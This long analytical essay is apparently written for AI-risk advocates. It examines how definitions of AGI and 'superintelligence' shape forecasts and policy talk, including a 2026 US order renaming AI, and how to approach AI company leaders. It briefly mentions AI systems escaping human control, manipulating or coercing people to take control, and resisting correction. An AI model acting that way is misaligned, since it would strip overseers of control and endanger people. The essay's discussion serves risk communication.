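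In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' forecasts depend heavily on which definition they are given. The surveys ask some participants about *high-level machine intelligence*, which is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about *full automation of labour*, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than a human. Researchers put full automation decades later than high-level machine intelligence, even though occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should be possible as soon as high-level machine intelligence exists, if not earlier.

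The table gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reached 50%. The dates for full automation in the 2022 and 2023 surveys come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, and the others come from Portfolio.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
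| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 (published in September 2026) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In the latest round, the choice of question changed the forecast date by 56 years. Eight years of progress in AI had made the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence only 19 years earlier, moving it from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042.

Nobody has established why the gap is so large. The report on the 2023 survey suggested that if both questions refer to the same event, the difference must come from their framing. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi suggested instead that respondents expect people to bar AI from at least one job, or expect someone somewhere to go on working. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly treats full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts' definition only requires that people *could* build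 the machines, so a respondent who read it literally would ignore laws and customs. Many may not have read it that way. Perhaps the word "occupation" also made respondents think of particular people, such as a nurse or a judge, while "every task" remained abstract.

An advocate therefore learns little from a researcher's predicted date without knowing which question the researcher was answering. Someone who says "not this century" about the automation of all jobs might have said "in fifteen years" if asked about tasks.

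Forecasts also differ widely depending on how demanding a standard the survey sets. High-level machine intelligence is a demanding standard because it requires a system to beat human workers at every task. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026, in Romanian) reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews that used a much weaker definition. The poll asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% thought such a system already existed, and another 44% expected one within five years. The poll was small and was conducted almost two years after AI Impacts' latest survey, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference in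 results. AI Impacts' comparison of tasks with occupations is stronger evidence because it drew both groups from the same pool of researchers.

Even when people agree on a date for AGI, an advocate may learn nothing about danger from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines AGI mainly by its performance at economically valuable work and deliberately leaves out whether the system pursues its own goals. A researcher could accept a 2035 forecast under that definition and still expect the system to be a tool that never resists anyone.

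### Executives back away from the word

In 2025 the heads of several AI companies also distanced themselves from the term. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2025) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he had always considered it a marketing term, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft called it unhelpful or, in some contexts, meaningless. Altman had already expressed doubts in a 2024 interview that Scientific American quotes. He said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and predicted that he and the interviewer would not agree even on the year it arrived.

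Their companies and others adopted new labels. Meta used "personal superintelligence", Microsoft "humanist superintelligence", Amazon "useful general intelligence" and Anthropic "powerful AI". According to Exame, the companies wanted to avoid confusion and public fear, and the meaning had hardly changed.

That is plausible, because most of the new words describe a system's character or the people it is supposed to help. "Humanist" and "useful" are reassuring, but they don't specify any capability a system must have, so nobody could check whether Microsoft or Amazon had succeeded. The executives may also have tired of arguing about a word that, as Toner complained, had become too vague. Public statements alone can't show which motive mattered more.

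People who avoid the term "AGI" are not necessarily sceptical about the technology. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A manager there might dismiss "AGI" as marketing and still expect something that most people would call AGI within a few years. An advocate would gain little by showing such a manager a graph of AI progress.

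### Dropping AGI as a research goal

Some academics want their field to give up AGI as a goal as well as a term. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that treating AGI this way makes researchers worse at choosing goals. They deliberately don't offer their own definition of AGI, and they describe six "traps" that talk of AGI aggravates.

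One trap is the "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Another, "generality debt", means relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for and how to test it. A "goal lottery" occurs when people adopt a goal because of money, fashion or luck, even though it has little scientific or social merit. The paper's example is OpenAI's definition, which makes economic value the measure of success. The other traps are bad science, the pretence that technical goals involve no political or ethical values, and the exclusion of other disciplines and communities.

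Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the term AGI because it hides people's disagreement about what it means. They note that disagreement about a concept, such as privacy or fairness, can be healthy because it lets the concept adapt to new circumstances. They recommend replacing the one general goal with several specific ones and giving people from outside the field a larger role in choosing them. They suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" if researchers need a common aim.

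The paper explains why some academics stop listening when they hear "AGI". They may regard the term as a cover for hype and poor experiments, whether or not they believe powerful AI is possible. An advocate can accept most of this criticism without weakening the risk argument, which doesn't need AGI to be a worthwhile goal. But changing academic priorities would do little about the danger if companies kept building more capable general systems under another name. And "benefiting human beings" is so broad that it could easily create its own illusion of consensus.

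### Two ways to score a system

Other researchers think making the term measurable would fix its vagueness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who warns of severe risks from AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about its progress, so people who disagree about AI can at least agree on a way to measure AGI.

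The method comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by analysing which tests the same people tend to do well on. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it and make each worth 10 points. They divide these into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 points each. An assessor gives the system tasks like those psychologists give people and adds up the points, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

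| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

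The separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. This fits Cotra's remark that AI agents are poor at learning on the job. Because every ability counts equally, a system that forgot everything it had just learned could score 90%, the same as a deaf system that most employers would find far more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say their score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict automation.

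The score also doesn't measure danger. Planning is only one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, and the list of abilities doesn't include hacking or persuasion. A system could meet Carlsmith's conditions for an APS system with a score well below 100%. A system that scored 100% by matching an educated adult at everything could still fall short of the best human hackers.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a different method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The team includes Shane Legg, who helped bring the term AGI into use. They criticise earlier measures, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

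Their list also has ten entries. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine the others. The evaluation has three stages:

1. Assessors test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, so that developers can't train on the answers, and an independent party checks the tasks and results.
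2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the adult population with at least a secondary education.
3. The assessors work out what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles instead of one total score. A system might beat 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning, and the profile would show this weakness, which an average could obscure. Burnell and colleagues describe several possible profiles, including one above the human median on every faculty and one at the 99th percentile on all ten.

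Reaching even the median on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well under half.

The DeepMind framework can't yet settle an argument about a real system. The paper's profiles are of imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also recommend testing a model together with its built-in tools, which reflects how people use it but makes the score partly dependent on those tools. The claims about unintended goals and resistance to correction concern a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, and the paper leaves those for later work.

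Both methods have another problem. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a good score on a human exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could do in the world. Psychologists validated their tests on people, whose skills tend to go together, but an AI system with uneven abilities may have one skill without the other. Using private and varied tasks reduces this problem, though Burnell and colleagues accept that companies still have to test systems on the work they will do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would add that any choice of abilities reflects somebody's values, including the decision to count hearing music as much as mathematics.

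### Naming milestones instead

Toner doubts that a better definition will rescue the word. She thinks people mostly use AGI in two ways. Sometimes they mean that AI still has a long way to improve, and then she suggests simply saying "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". At other times they mean that the world will change once AI reaches a certain point, and then they should name the point and explain what would change. She gives four examples:

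- Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as humans could cause massive job losses from which people could not recover.
- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people to supply its energy and chips, and could dispense with them.
- Conscious AI, or AI that deserved moral consideration for some other reason, should change how people treat it.

Some of these milestones are easier to recognise than others. An AI company can measure how much of its research still needs people, but there is no accepted test for consciousness, so that milestone might start as many arguments as AGI does. Each of the others requires listeners to accept a different claim. A manager worried about job losses doesn't have to believe in an intelligence explosion, and an advocate can discuss automated research without claiming that AI will match humans at everything.

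Cotra described the third example at length in Planned Obsolescence. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely with the machinery it already had. The systems would have to operate robots that repaired power stations, data centres and other robots. More efficient software might make room for more copies at first, but the systems would eventually need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build power plants. Over longer periods they would have to replace exhausted materials, invent new technology and survive events such as geomagnetic storms. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had proposed a similar definition of AGI itself.

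The milestone of a self-sufficient AI population depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. If humans still built all the power stations, even very capable AI systems might shut down for lack of robots. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and that one is more likely than not within ten.

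She finds standard definitions "bloodless". Phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" bore people, and readers can interpret them very differently without noticing. Her milestone reveals these differences. She suspects that many people who say AGI has already arrived would find her ten-year forecast absurd. Their claim makes them sound more optimistic about AI than she is, though they expect much less from it.

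Cotra also chose this milestone because it bears directly on extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would destroy themselves too. But developers would need safeguards long before the milestone. She points out that AI systems might take control while they still depended on people, by manipulating or coercing them, and that there will probably be a period when nobody knows whether the last human workers are replaceable.

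Vivid milestones may also suit some audiences better than others. Machine learning researchers ranked one of Cotra's essays near the bottom in Gates and Burns's test, and some of Field's respondents complained about dramatic stories. Scientists usually write in unemotional language. A researcher who hears about robots mining quartz after a plague may remember only the plague, so automated AI research is probably a better milestone to start with. Cotra's milestone seems more useful later in a conversation, for finding out what two people disagree about.

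Sacher and colleagues, who surveyed US adults and Anthropic's staff, show how milestones can do this. They asked about specific achievements by 2030:

| Expectation for 2030 | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% of adults | 91% |
| AI can do at least 80% of the respondent's current work | 5% of workers | Over half |

A question about AGI might have shown only that Anthropic's staff were more optimistic. These answers show that many more Americans expect AI to make a great scientific discovery than expect it to take over most of their own job. Those expectations are consistent if AI is jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was similarly strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will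 be able to do than about how those abilities would affect jobs. An advocate could apply this method to the risk argument by asking about separate abilities and then about their consequences.

### The case for keeping the word

AGI is still in use despite these problems, and Toner doesn't expect it to disappear overnight. People outside the field recognise it, while "self-sufficient AI population" needs a paragraph of explanation. The term also appears in OpenAI's charter, so critics of the company's stated goal have to use it. If they abandoned it, OpenAI would find it easier to treat the goal as something other people had imagined.

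Toner likes the slang term "AGI-pilled", for people who think AI will soon become extremely good and important, because it doesn't commit them to a definition of AGI. This vagueness may even help an advocate who only wants to know whether a listener takes rapid progress seriously.

Replacements for "AGI" become vague too. "General-purpose AI" was supposed to mean something different, and Toner makes fun of how hard it is to tell the two apart. She still recommends "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because such AI is still distant enough that people can use the word as they once used "AGI." One reader of her post disagreed, saying that people who gain from claiming to have built AGI caused much of the confusion about the term, and that the same thing was starting to happen to "superintelligence." In September 2026, the US government began using "superintelligence" for AI in general,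 which suggests that the reader was right.

If people blur the term for commercial and political reasons, they will do the same to a new one as soon as it becomes popular. But a term that nobody markets can cause confusion too. "High-level machine intelligence" has a written definition and is almost unknown outside surveys, yet researchers gave very different dates when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. People will also argue about milestones. If an AI system does all of a company's research but a person approves the budget, some will say the research is fully automated and others will deny it, but both sides can at least check what that person does.

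Advocates therefore have more reason to use the term AGI when quoting someone else's aim than when making a forecast or proposing a rule. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI would be "simply impossible". With an OpenAI manager, though, the charter is a good starting point. The advocate can ask which work counts as "economically valuable", how much of it the next model will do without supervision, and who could stop the model if it went wrong.

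## How superintelligence went from avoided word to official label

In 2023, people who worried about AI were advising each other not to say "superintelligence". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared six terms for advocates who talk to government officials and other non-specialists. It listed "superintelligence" as probably one of the two worst choices, because the word "sounds to many people like sci-fi". Three years later, the White House told federal agencies to use the word for all AI. Now, when advocates say "superintelligence", a listener may think they mean the chatbot on a phone.

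### Six terms compared

| Term | What it covers | What it suggests to listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | The most advanced models at a given time | Discovery and innovation, though one person thought of colonialism. Sympathy with industry, which had adopted the term |
| Advanced AI | Whatever the speaker says counts as advanced | Very little |
| General-purpose AI | Systems that can do a wide range of tasks, including GPT-4 | Mainstream policy work. Less speculative than AGI |
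| AGI | Systems that can do a wide range of tasks, usually at human level or above | Science fiction, or marketing hype to some people in AI ethics |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Jargon |
| Superintelligence | AI that is smarter than humans, often much smarter | Science fiction, Nick Bostrom's book and perhaps OpenAI |

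The author preferred "advanced AI" as a default because it was neutral, but warned that a speaker would have to define "advanced". "Frontier AI" suited discussions of the newest models but left out older ones, which can also be dangerous and which more people can get hold of.

Even "frontier" had two meanings by then. Most people used it for the newest models, but one influential 2023 paper defined frontier models by whether they could have dangerous capabilities, so a model could still count as "frontier" long after better ones appeared. "Transformative AI" was a worse term, because Ajeya Cotra had taken it to mean software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. That seemed to the guide's author to play down other effects, such as extinction.

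The author had three further complaints about "superintelligence". It could divide advocates from people in AI ethics, because it so obviously refers to future systems. Many people associated it with Bostrom. And an AI system could be extremely dangerous without being much smarter than a human, so the word might exclude some of the systems advocates feared.

These were one person's expectations, with comments from colleagues in AI governance, and the author did not test the terms on listeners. One colleague disliked any word suggesting that AI suddenly becomes catastrophic at some point, and preferred "increasingly advanced AI systems". The author also briefly warned about "God-like AI", a phrase then appearing in the press. It might be persuasive, but the suggestion of extreme power could make some people want their own side to build it.

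### Companies and campaigners take up the word

OpenAI was already writing about the "governance of superintelligence" in 2023. In June 2025, Sam Altman declared that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence" (AI News, 2025). That summer, Meta was hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple for its new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In *Meta's 'superintelligence' isn't here yet*, Duffy (2025) defined superintelligence for CNN's readers as the theoretical point at which AI becomes smarter than all humans at all knowledge work. Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a personal superintelligence, which would leave them more time for "creating and connecting". Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* set a higher standard than Duffy's definition, describing a system that goes "far beyond human-level performance across all conceivable activities".

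The companies had made "superintelligence" sound like a product, but they still used the word for an AI that did not yet exist. Their use of the word helped advocates who warned about superintelligence. In 2023 these advocates had to defend the idea that anyone was trying to build it, and by the middle of 2025 they could quote the chief executives to support that idea.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, did much the same in its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. In the introduction, it noted that leading companies aimed to build AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It then called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories ranged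 from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

People with so little in common could sign the statement partly because it was short and left out enforcement. It defined "superintelligence" in the introduction rather than in the call for a ban, but that hardly mattered in 2025, because nobody would have thought the word covered simple tools like spam filters.

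### The executive order

At an AI summit in July 2025, Donald Trump complained about the word "artificial" and said, "We should change the name," according to The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI*. He announced the change to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* reports that he promised all US documents would use "the much more accurate term 'super'" and hoped the world's would too. He argued that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* adds that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new term at the UN Security Council the next day.

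A week after the speech, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints the text, which has four main provisions:

- As far as the law permits, executive departments and agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". This applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents.
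- Agencies need not alter earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents.
- Unless a later presidential action or an Act of Congress changes it, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as "artificial intelligence".
- The president's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new legal definition and to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing one.

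The order covers only the executive branch, so companies, universities, courts and state governments can keep using "AI". Federal statutes also keep the old term. The U.S. Code's *Definitions*, from which the order takes its definition, includes a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee.

Under that statute, AI is any machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives" by predicting, recommending or deciding things that affect a real or virtual environment. The definition sets no minimum level of ability. A spam filter predicts which messages are junk and a navigation app recommends a route, so both now count as Super Intelligence. The phrase "human-defined objectives" also fits poorly with the risk argument, which concerns systems that learn goals nobody defined for them. Such a system would presumably still qualify if its developers had trained it for some purpose,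 but an official applying the definition would have no reason to ask what it had learned.

The order defines the term broadly enough to include spam filters, which doesn't fit the order's reasons for the change. Its first section praises frontier systems that do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". The science adviser's proposal has to reflect those greater capabilities, so it could be narrower than the current definition. If Congress then passed it, "Super Intelligence" would have a third meaning, roughly today's best models, which would still fall short of what Bostrom meant.

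The official reason for the new name is that it captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Hindustan Times interprets the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, dismissed the change as "just marketing" in a quote published in The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*. Either way, the White House chose the word because it suggests great power. The 2023 guide had warned that "God-like AI" might appeal to people for the same reason.

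### Who switched and who didn't

On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) reported that the government's website, ai.gov, now displayed "SI.gov" in huge letters, though the SI.gov address led to an error page.

Elon Musk said that AI was "no more" and promised to rename his company SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, approved of "SI" (superintelligence), saying that nobody wants an artificial sweetener. SpaceX's third-quarter results included a "Super Intelligence (SI)" segment with $7.6 billion in revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips*. The segment operates the chatbot Grok and rents out computing capacity.

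Other executives were slower to change. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* summarises a CNBC report on the third-quarter earnings calls. Zuckerberg and Musk said "super intelligence", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon kept "AI", in Amazon's case despite Bezos's enthusiasm.

On 22 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) repeated a Yahoo Finance social media post claiming that all three companies had replaced "AI" with "SI" in that week's earnings releases. But The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) shows that Microsoft published its results on 28 October, so the post can't have been describing Microsoft's earnings release.

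The post was probably about Nadella's annual letter, which ANI's *Microsoft working to reduce AI costs, expand ecosystem as global adoption rises* covered on the same day. The letter includes the phrase "as Super Intelligence moves from experimentation to broad adoption", so he seems to have used the new term there and the old one on the earnings call six days later. Microsoft is therefore a poor example for anyone claiming that the industry has either accepted or rejected the change.

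Nadella's sentence also shows how far the word's meaning had moved within one company. Microsoft AI had used "superintelligence" for a future system that does everything better than people. Customers can't be broadly adopting a system that doesn't exist yet, so Nadella must have meant the AI that Microsoft already sells.

### What listeners may now think the warning means

Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told the BBC he doubted the general public would adopt the term. Even if he is right, the term can still cause confusion if some listeners have seen it in a government document or an earnings report.

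Suppose an advocate tells a researcher or manager that superintelligence is dangerous. The warning will seem absurd to a listener who has just watched a chatbot get a train time wrong. Another may agree at once, but be thinking of electricity prices, fake videos or lost jobs. The advocate might then believe that this second listener accepts a risk of human extinction, though they never discussed it.

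The new meaning also leads a sceptic to skip the first step of the four-step argument, which is a forecast, because under the official definition superintelligence arrived decades ago. The claims about unintended goals and resistance to correction then seem to be about familiar products such as spam filters. An advocate could spend a long time defending instrumental convergence to a listener whose experience of those products seems to contradict it.

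Spelling does little to prevent confusion between the order's term and the technical one. The order uses two capitalised words, while technical writers generally use one lowercase word. The two sound the same, and reporters don't keep to the distinction. 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* prints Trump's term as "superintelligence", and ANI uses both spellings in one article about Nadella's letter.

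Before the order, a federal agency could write, "AI may develop into superintelligence." Under the new rule, the sentence becomes "SI may develop into superintelligence", which sounds as if nothing will happen, so officials would have to describe the future system at length instead. Tom's Guide raises a similar problem for readers, who could not tell whether a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" meant current chatbots, more autonomous agents or a hypothetical system smarter than any human.

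Opinion polls could mislead in the same way. Suppose a pollster asks whether governments should prohibit superintelligence. Half the respondents think of a future system that surpasses everyone, and 60% of them say yes. The other half think of AI in general, and 20% of them say yes. The pollster reports 40% support, which describes neither half. If four-fifths of respondents used the broader official meaning a year later, support would appear to fall to 28% even though nobody had changed their mind about either kind of system.

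AI researchers are probably less prone to this confusion, since most of them knew the technical sense first, but the word may now sound political to them. After Trump called people who said "AI" the enemy, a researcher may take using "SI" as support for him and refusing to use it as opposition. Writing for managers at companies that have adopted the term takes more care, because their employer may use it for products already on sale.

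In November 2026, the technical sense was still in use at Meta. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, posted that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he didn't mean Trump's alternative word for AI. Weeks earlier, Meta's chief executive had used "super intelligence" in place of "AI" on an earnings call.

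Two members of Congress responded to Wang in different terms. Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on "artificial superintelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial", but restoring it makes the technical meaning somewhat clearer. Bernie Sanders spoke of artificial intelligence "becoming independent of human control". Listeners can understand the danger from that phrase without a definition of superintelligence.

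### Does official use make the danger easier to discuss?

The Talking Points Memo opinion article *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* argues that the new name "normalizes the danger". When the government and the largest companies present superintelligence as something America should build, people ask how to win instead of whether anyone should build it. The article adds that this speeds up the race with China, which is what people who fear uncontrolled AI most want to avoid.

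The argument relies on the technical meaning of superintelligence, while the order uses the official one. An official who says America must lead in Super Intelligence may mean only that it must lead in AI, which officials were already saying before the name changed. Trump's opposition to slowing down also explains more of the race than his vocabulary does. Still, people who approve of one thing can easily come to approve of another with the same name. Someone who has read for a year about the "limitless opportunities" of Super Intelligence may find it strange to hear that superintelligence could kill everyone.

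There is also a case for using the word "superintelligence" with federal managers. Advocates avoided it in 2023 because they expected people to laugh at it, but a manager would find it hard to laugh at a word in her own agency's reports. Trump has also hinted at a danger. At a campaign rally in Arizona on 14 October, he said that the technology "can become too 'super'" and that people had to keep an eye on it. An advocate could ask the manager what "too super" would look like and who in her agency would notice.

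The remark doesn't commit Trump to much. 1news.az points out that in September he had called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a myth. He did sign an agreement with the heads of large technology companies that provides for internal monitoring and independent audits, so his officials may be more receptive to arguments about oversight than to arguments about extinction.

The new name probably does the risk argument more harm than good. It makes the word somewhat less embarrassing to use, but advocates had already gained much of that benefit in 2025, when companies began to announce superintelligence as their goal, and those announcements left the technical meaning intact. To test this, an experimenter could give people the same warning with "superintelligence", "Super Intelligence" or a plain description, then ask which systems they thought it was about.

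### Repairing an ambiguous sentence

An advocate might make this request to a product manager: "Companies should not release superintelligence until independent testers have shown that people can control it."

| | Official meaning | Technical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What the word covers | All AI, from spam filters to the newest models | AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains |
| Have companies already released it? | Yes, many times | No |
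| What the request requires now | Independent tests of every AI product before release | Nothing, until somebody is about to release such a system |
| A manager's likely reply | "We could never ship anything." | "Fine, but we don't have one." |

The same manager could give both replies on the same day, and both would reflect the same opinions. The first would sound hostile to safety testing and the second supportive of it, so an advocate who heard only one of them would plan the wrong next conversation.

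A definition fixed for this one argument removes the ambiguity:

> By "superintelligence" I mean an AI system, or a group of them working together, that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including science, programming, persuasion and long-term planning. I don't mean what the federal government calls Super Intelligence, which covers every chatbot and spam filter. Companies should not release superintelligence until independent testers have shown that people can control it.

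The request at the end is word for word the same, so the advocate has not weakened it. The definition excludes both a spam filter and a model that wins mathematics competitions but can't plan a long project. Like Bostrom's, it includes large numbers of copies working together. The extra sentence naming the official meaning is useful because a listener who knows only that meaning might otherwise take the definition as a boast about current products.

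In conversation, "AI much more capable than any of us, which nobody has built yet" will usually do. The long version is better for a petition or a policy, where readers can't ask what the writer meant. That definition should appear next to the request, since people often quote a request without its introduction. For example, anyone who reads only the thirty words of the *Statement on Superintelligence* with the official definition in mind will conclude that its signatories want to ban navigation apps.

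The repaired definition still doesn't cover a system that is better than any human at hacking and ordinary at everything else. An advocate worried about such a system should name the skill instead of using "superintelligence". The definition also gives the manager nothing to do this year, because he can still truthfully answer that his company has no system that meets it. To get a decision from him, the advocate would have to ask which test result on a model already in training would make the company stop and check.

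## Approaching the people who run AI companies

A product manager can order more tests, but only a company's leaders can hold back its most advanced model or propose a joint slowdown to its rivals. Two proposals for persuading these leaders start from different assumptions about what they already know. *Preparing for "The Talk" with AI projects*, a 2020 blog post, predicts that most people involved in the decision will know too little about the danger. In *Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022), Thane Ruthenis assumes that they have heard the argument and rejected it.

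### Rehearsing "The Talk"

"The Talk" is a discussion in which an AI team must decide whether to deploy or enlarge a powerful system or wait for more safety research. Someone says that the design is too new for the usual worries to apply, or that a simple precaution has dealt with them. The writer wanted such discussions to end in a short delay, and guessed that one extra month would increase the total good AI safety and policy work by about 10%. By then more serious people would be paying attention and would have better evidence of what the AI was like.

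Advocates would look for people who might take part in such a discussion and who were already worried, and would give them:

- lists of known safety strategies and known problems, so that they could check the team's reasons for confidence and ask how the design handled each problem;
- versions of the main arguments rewritten for "skeptical and impatient AI researchers";
- coaching, both for people who get flustered and for people who come across as arrogant or paranoid;
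- role-play, like the mock thesis defences that academics hold. One suggested exercise is to convince a sceptical friend that their favourite AI design might kill them if it worked.

The lists are probably the most useful part for a manager, who can more easily delay a launch over one unanswered question than over a general fear.

A commenter called it condescending to describe a team's safety plan as amateur when the team knew its system better than any outsider. The commenter also thought the writer had reached a conclusion before seeing the system. The writer answered that people can be excellent at building AI and know little about safety, but conceded that a delay might sometimes be a mistake. A careful team could lose its lead to careless rivals while it waited. Someone in the role-play should therefore play a manager with a good reason to go ahead, since an advocate who has practised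 only against weak excuses will be unprepared for a good reason.

### Leaders who have already said no

Ruthenis borrowed a distinction from a paper on changing public opinion. Persuasion tries to change what people believe, while framing tries to change how much weight they give to beliefs they already have. Persuasion works badly on people who know a subject well, and a failed attempt makes the next one harder. Framing works better the more they know. Ruthenis expected researchers and managers to know about safety but give it too low a priority.

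A chief executive may agree that AI might escape human control but consider this a matter for the research department. An advocate could spend little time arguing the point and instead ask whether customers would stay after a serious accident, which makes the same danger part of a decision the executive already takes seriously.

Ruthenis also advised finding out why this person wasn't convinced and which words they respected or disliked. The two should look for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be wrong, instead of debating. Since a small number of people account for most progress in AI, Ruthenis thought it could be worth designing arguments for a single important leader.

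The paper was about public opinion, though, and few members of the public risk losing a company. Framing also won't persuade a leader who rejects the argument because one of its steps seems false. And an argument designed for one person can easily become manipulation. Ruthenis's rule of thumb for avoiding this is to drop any plan that would fail if everyone learned the reasoning behind it. An advocate could apply it by asking whether the executive would feel cheated after reading the advocate's notes.

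### Three models of a company leader

The two proposals imply different models of the audience. Many leaders say they aren't slowing down because their rivals would carry on, and that reason fits neither model.

| The leader | What should change the decision | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hasn't understood the argument | A clear explanation | An agreement with rivals |
| Understands it, but rejects one of its steps or the proposed remedy | Evidence about that step, or a better remedy | Hearing the argument again |
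| Accepts it, but fears losing to rivals | An agreement that binds rivals and that somebody can check | Further proof of the danger |

An invented example shows why the fear of rivals is hard to argue with. A chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. If her company slows down alone, it loses its lead and the chance falls only to 9%, because the others continue. If all the companies slow down, hers roughly keeps its lead and the chance falls to 5%. Persuading her that the original risk is 20% would double both reductions, but she would still lose the lead by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma.

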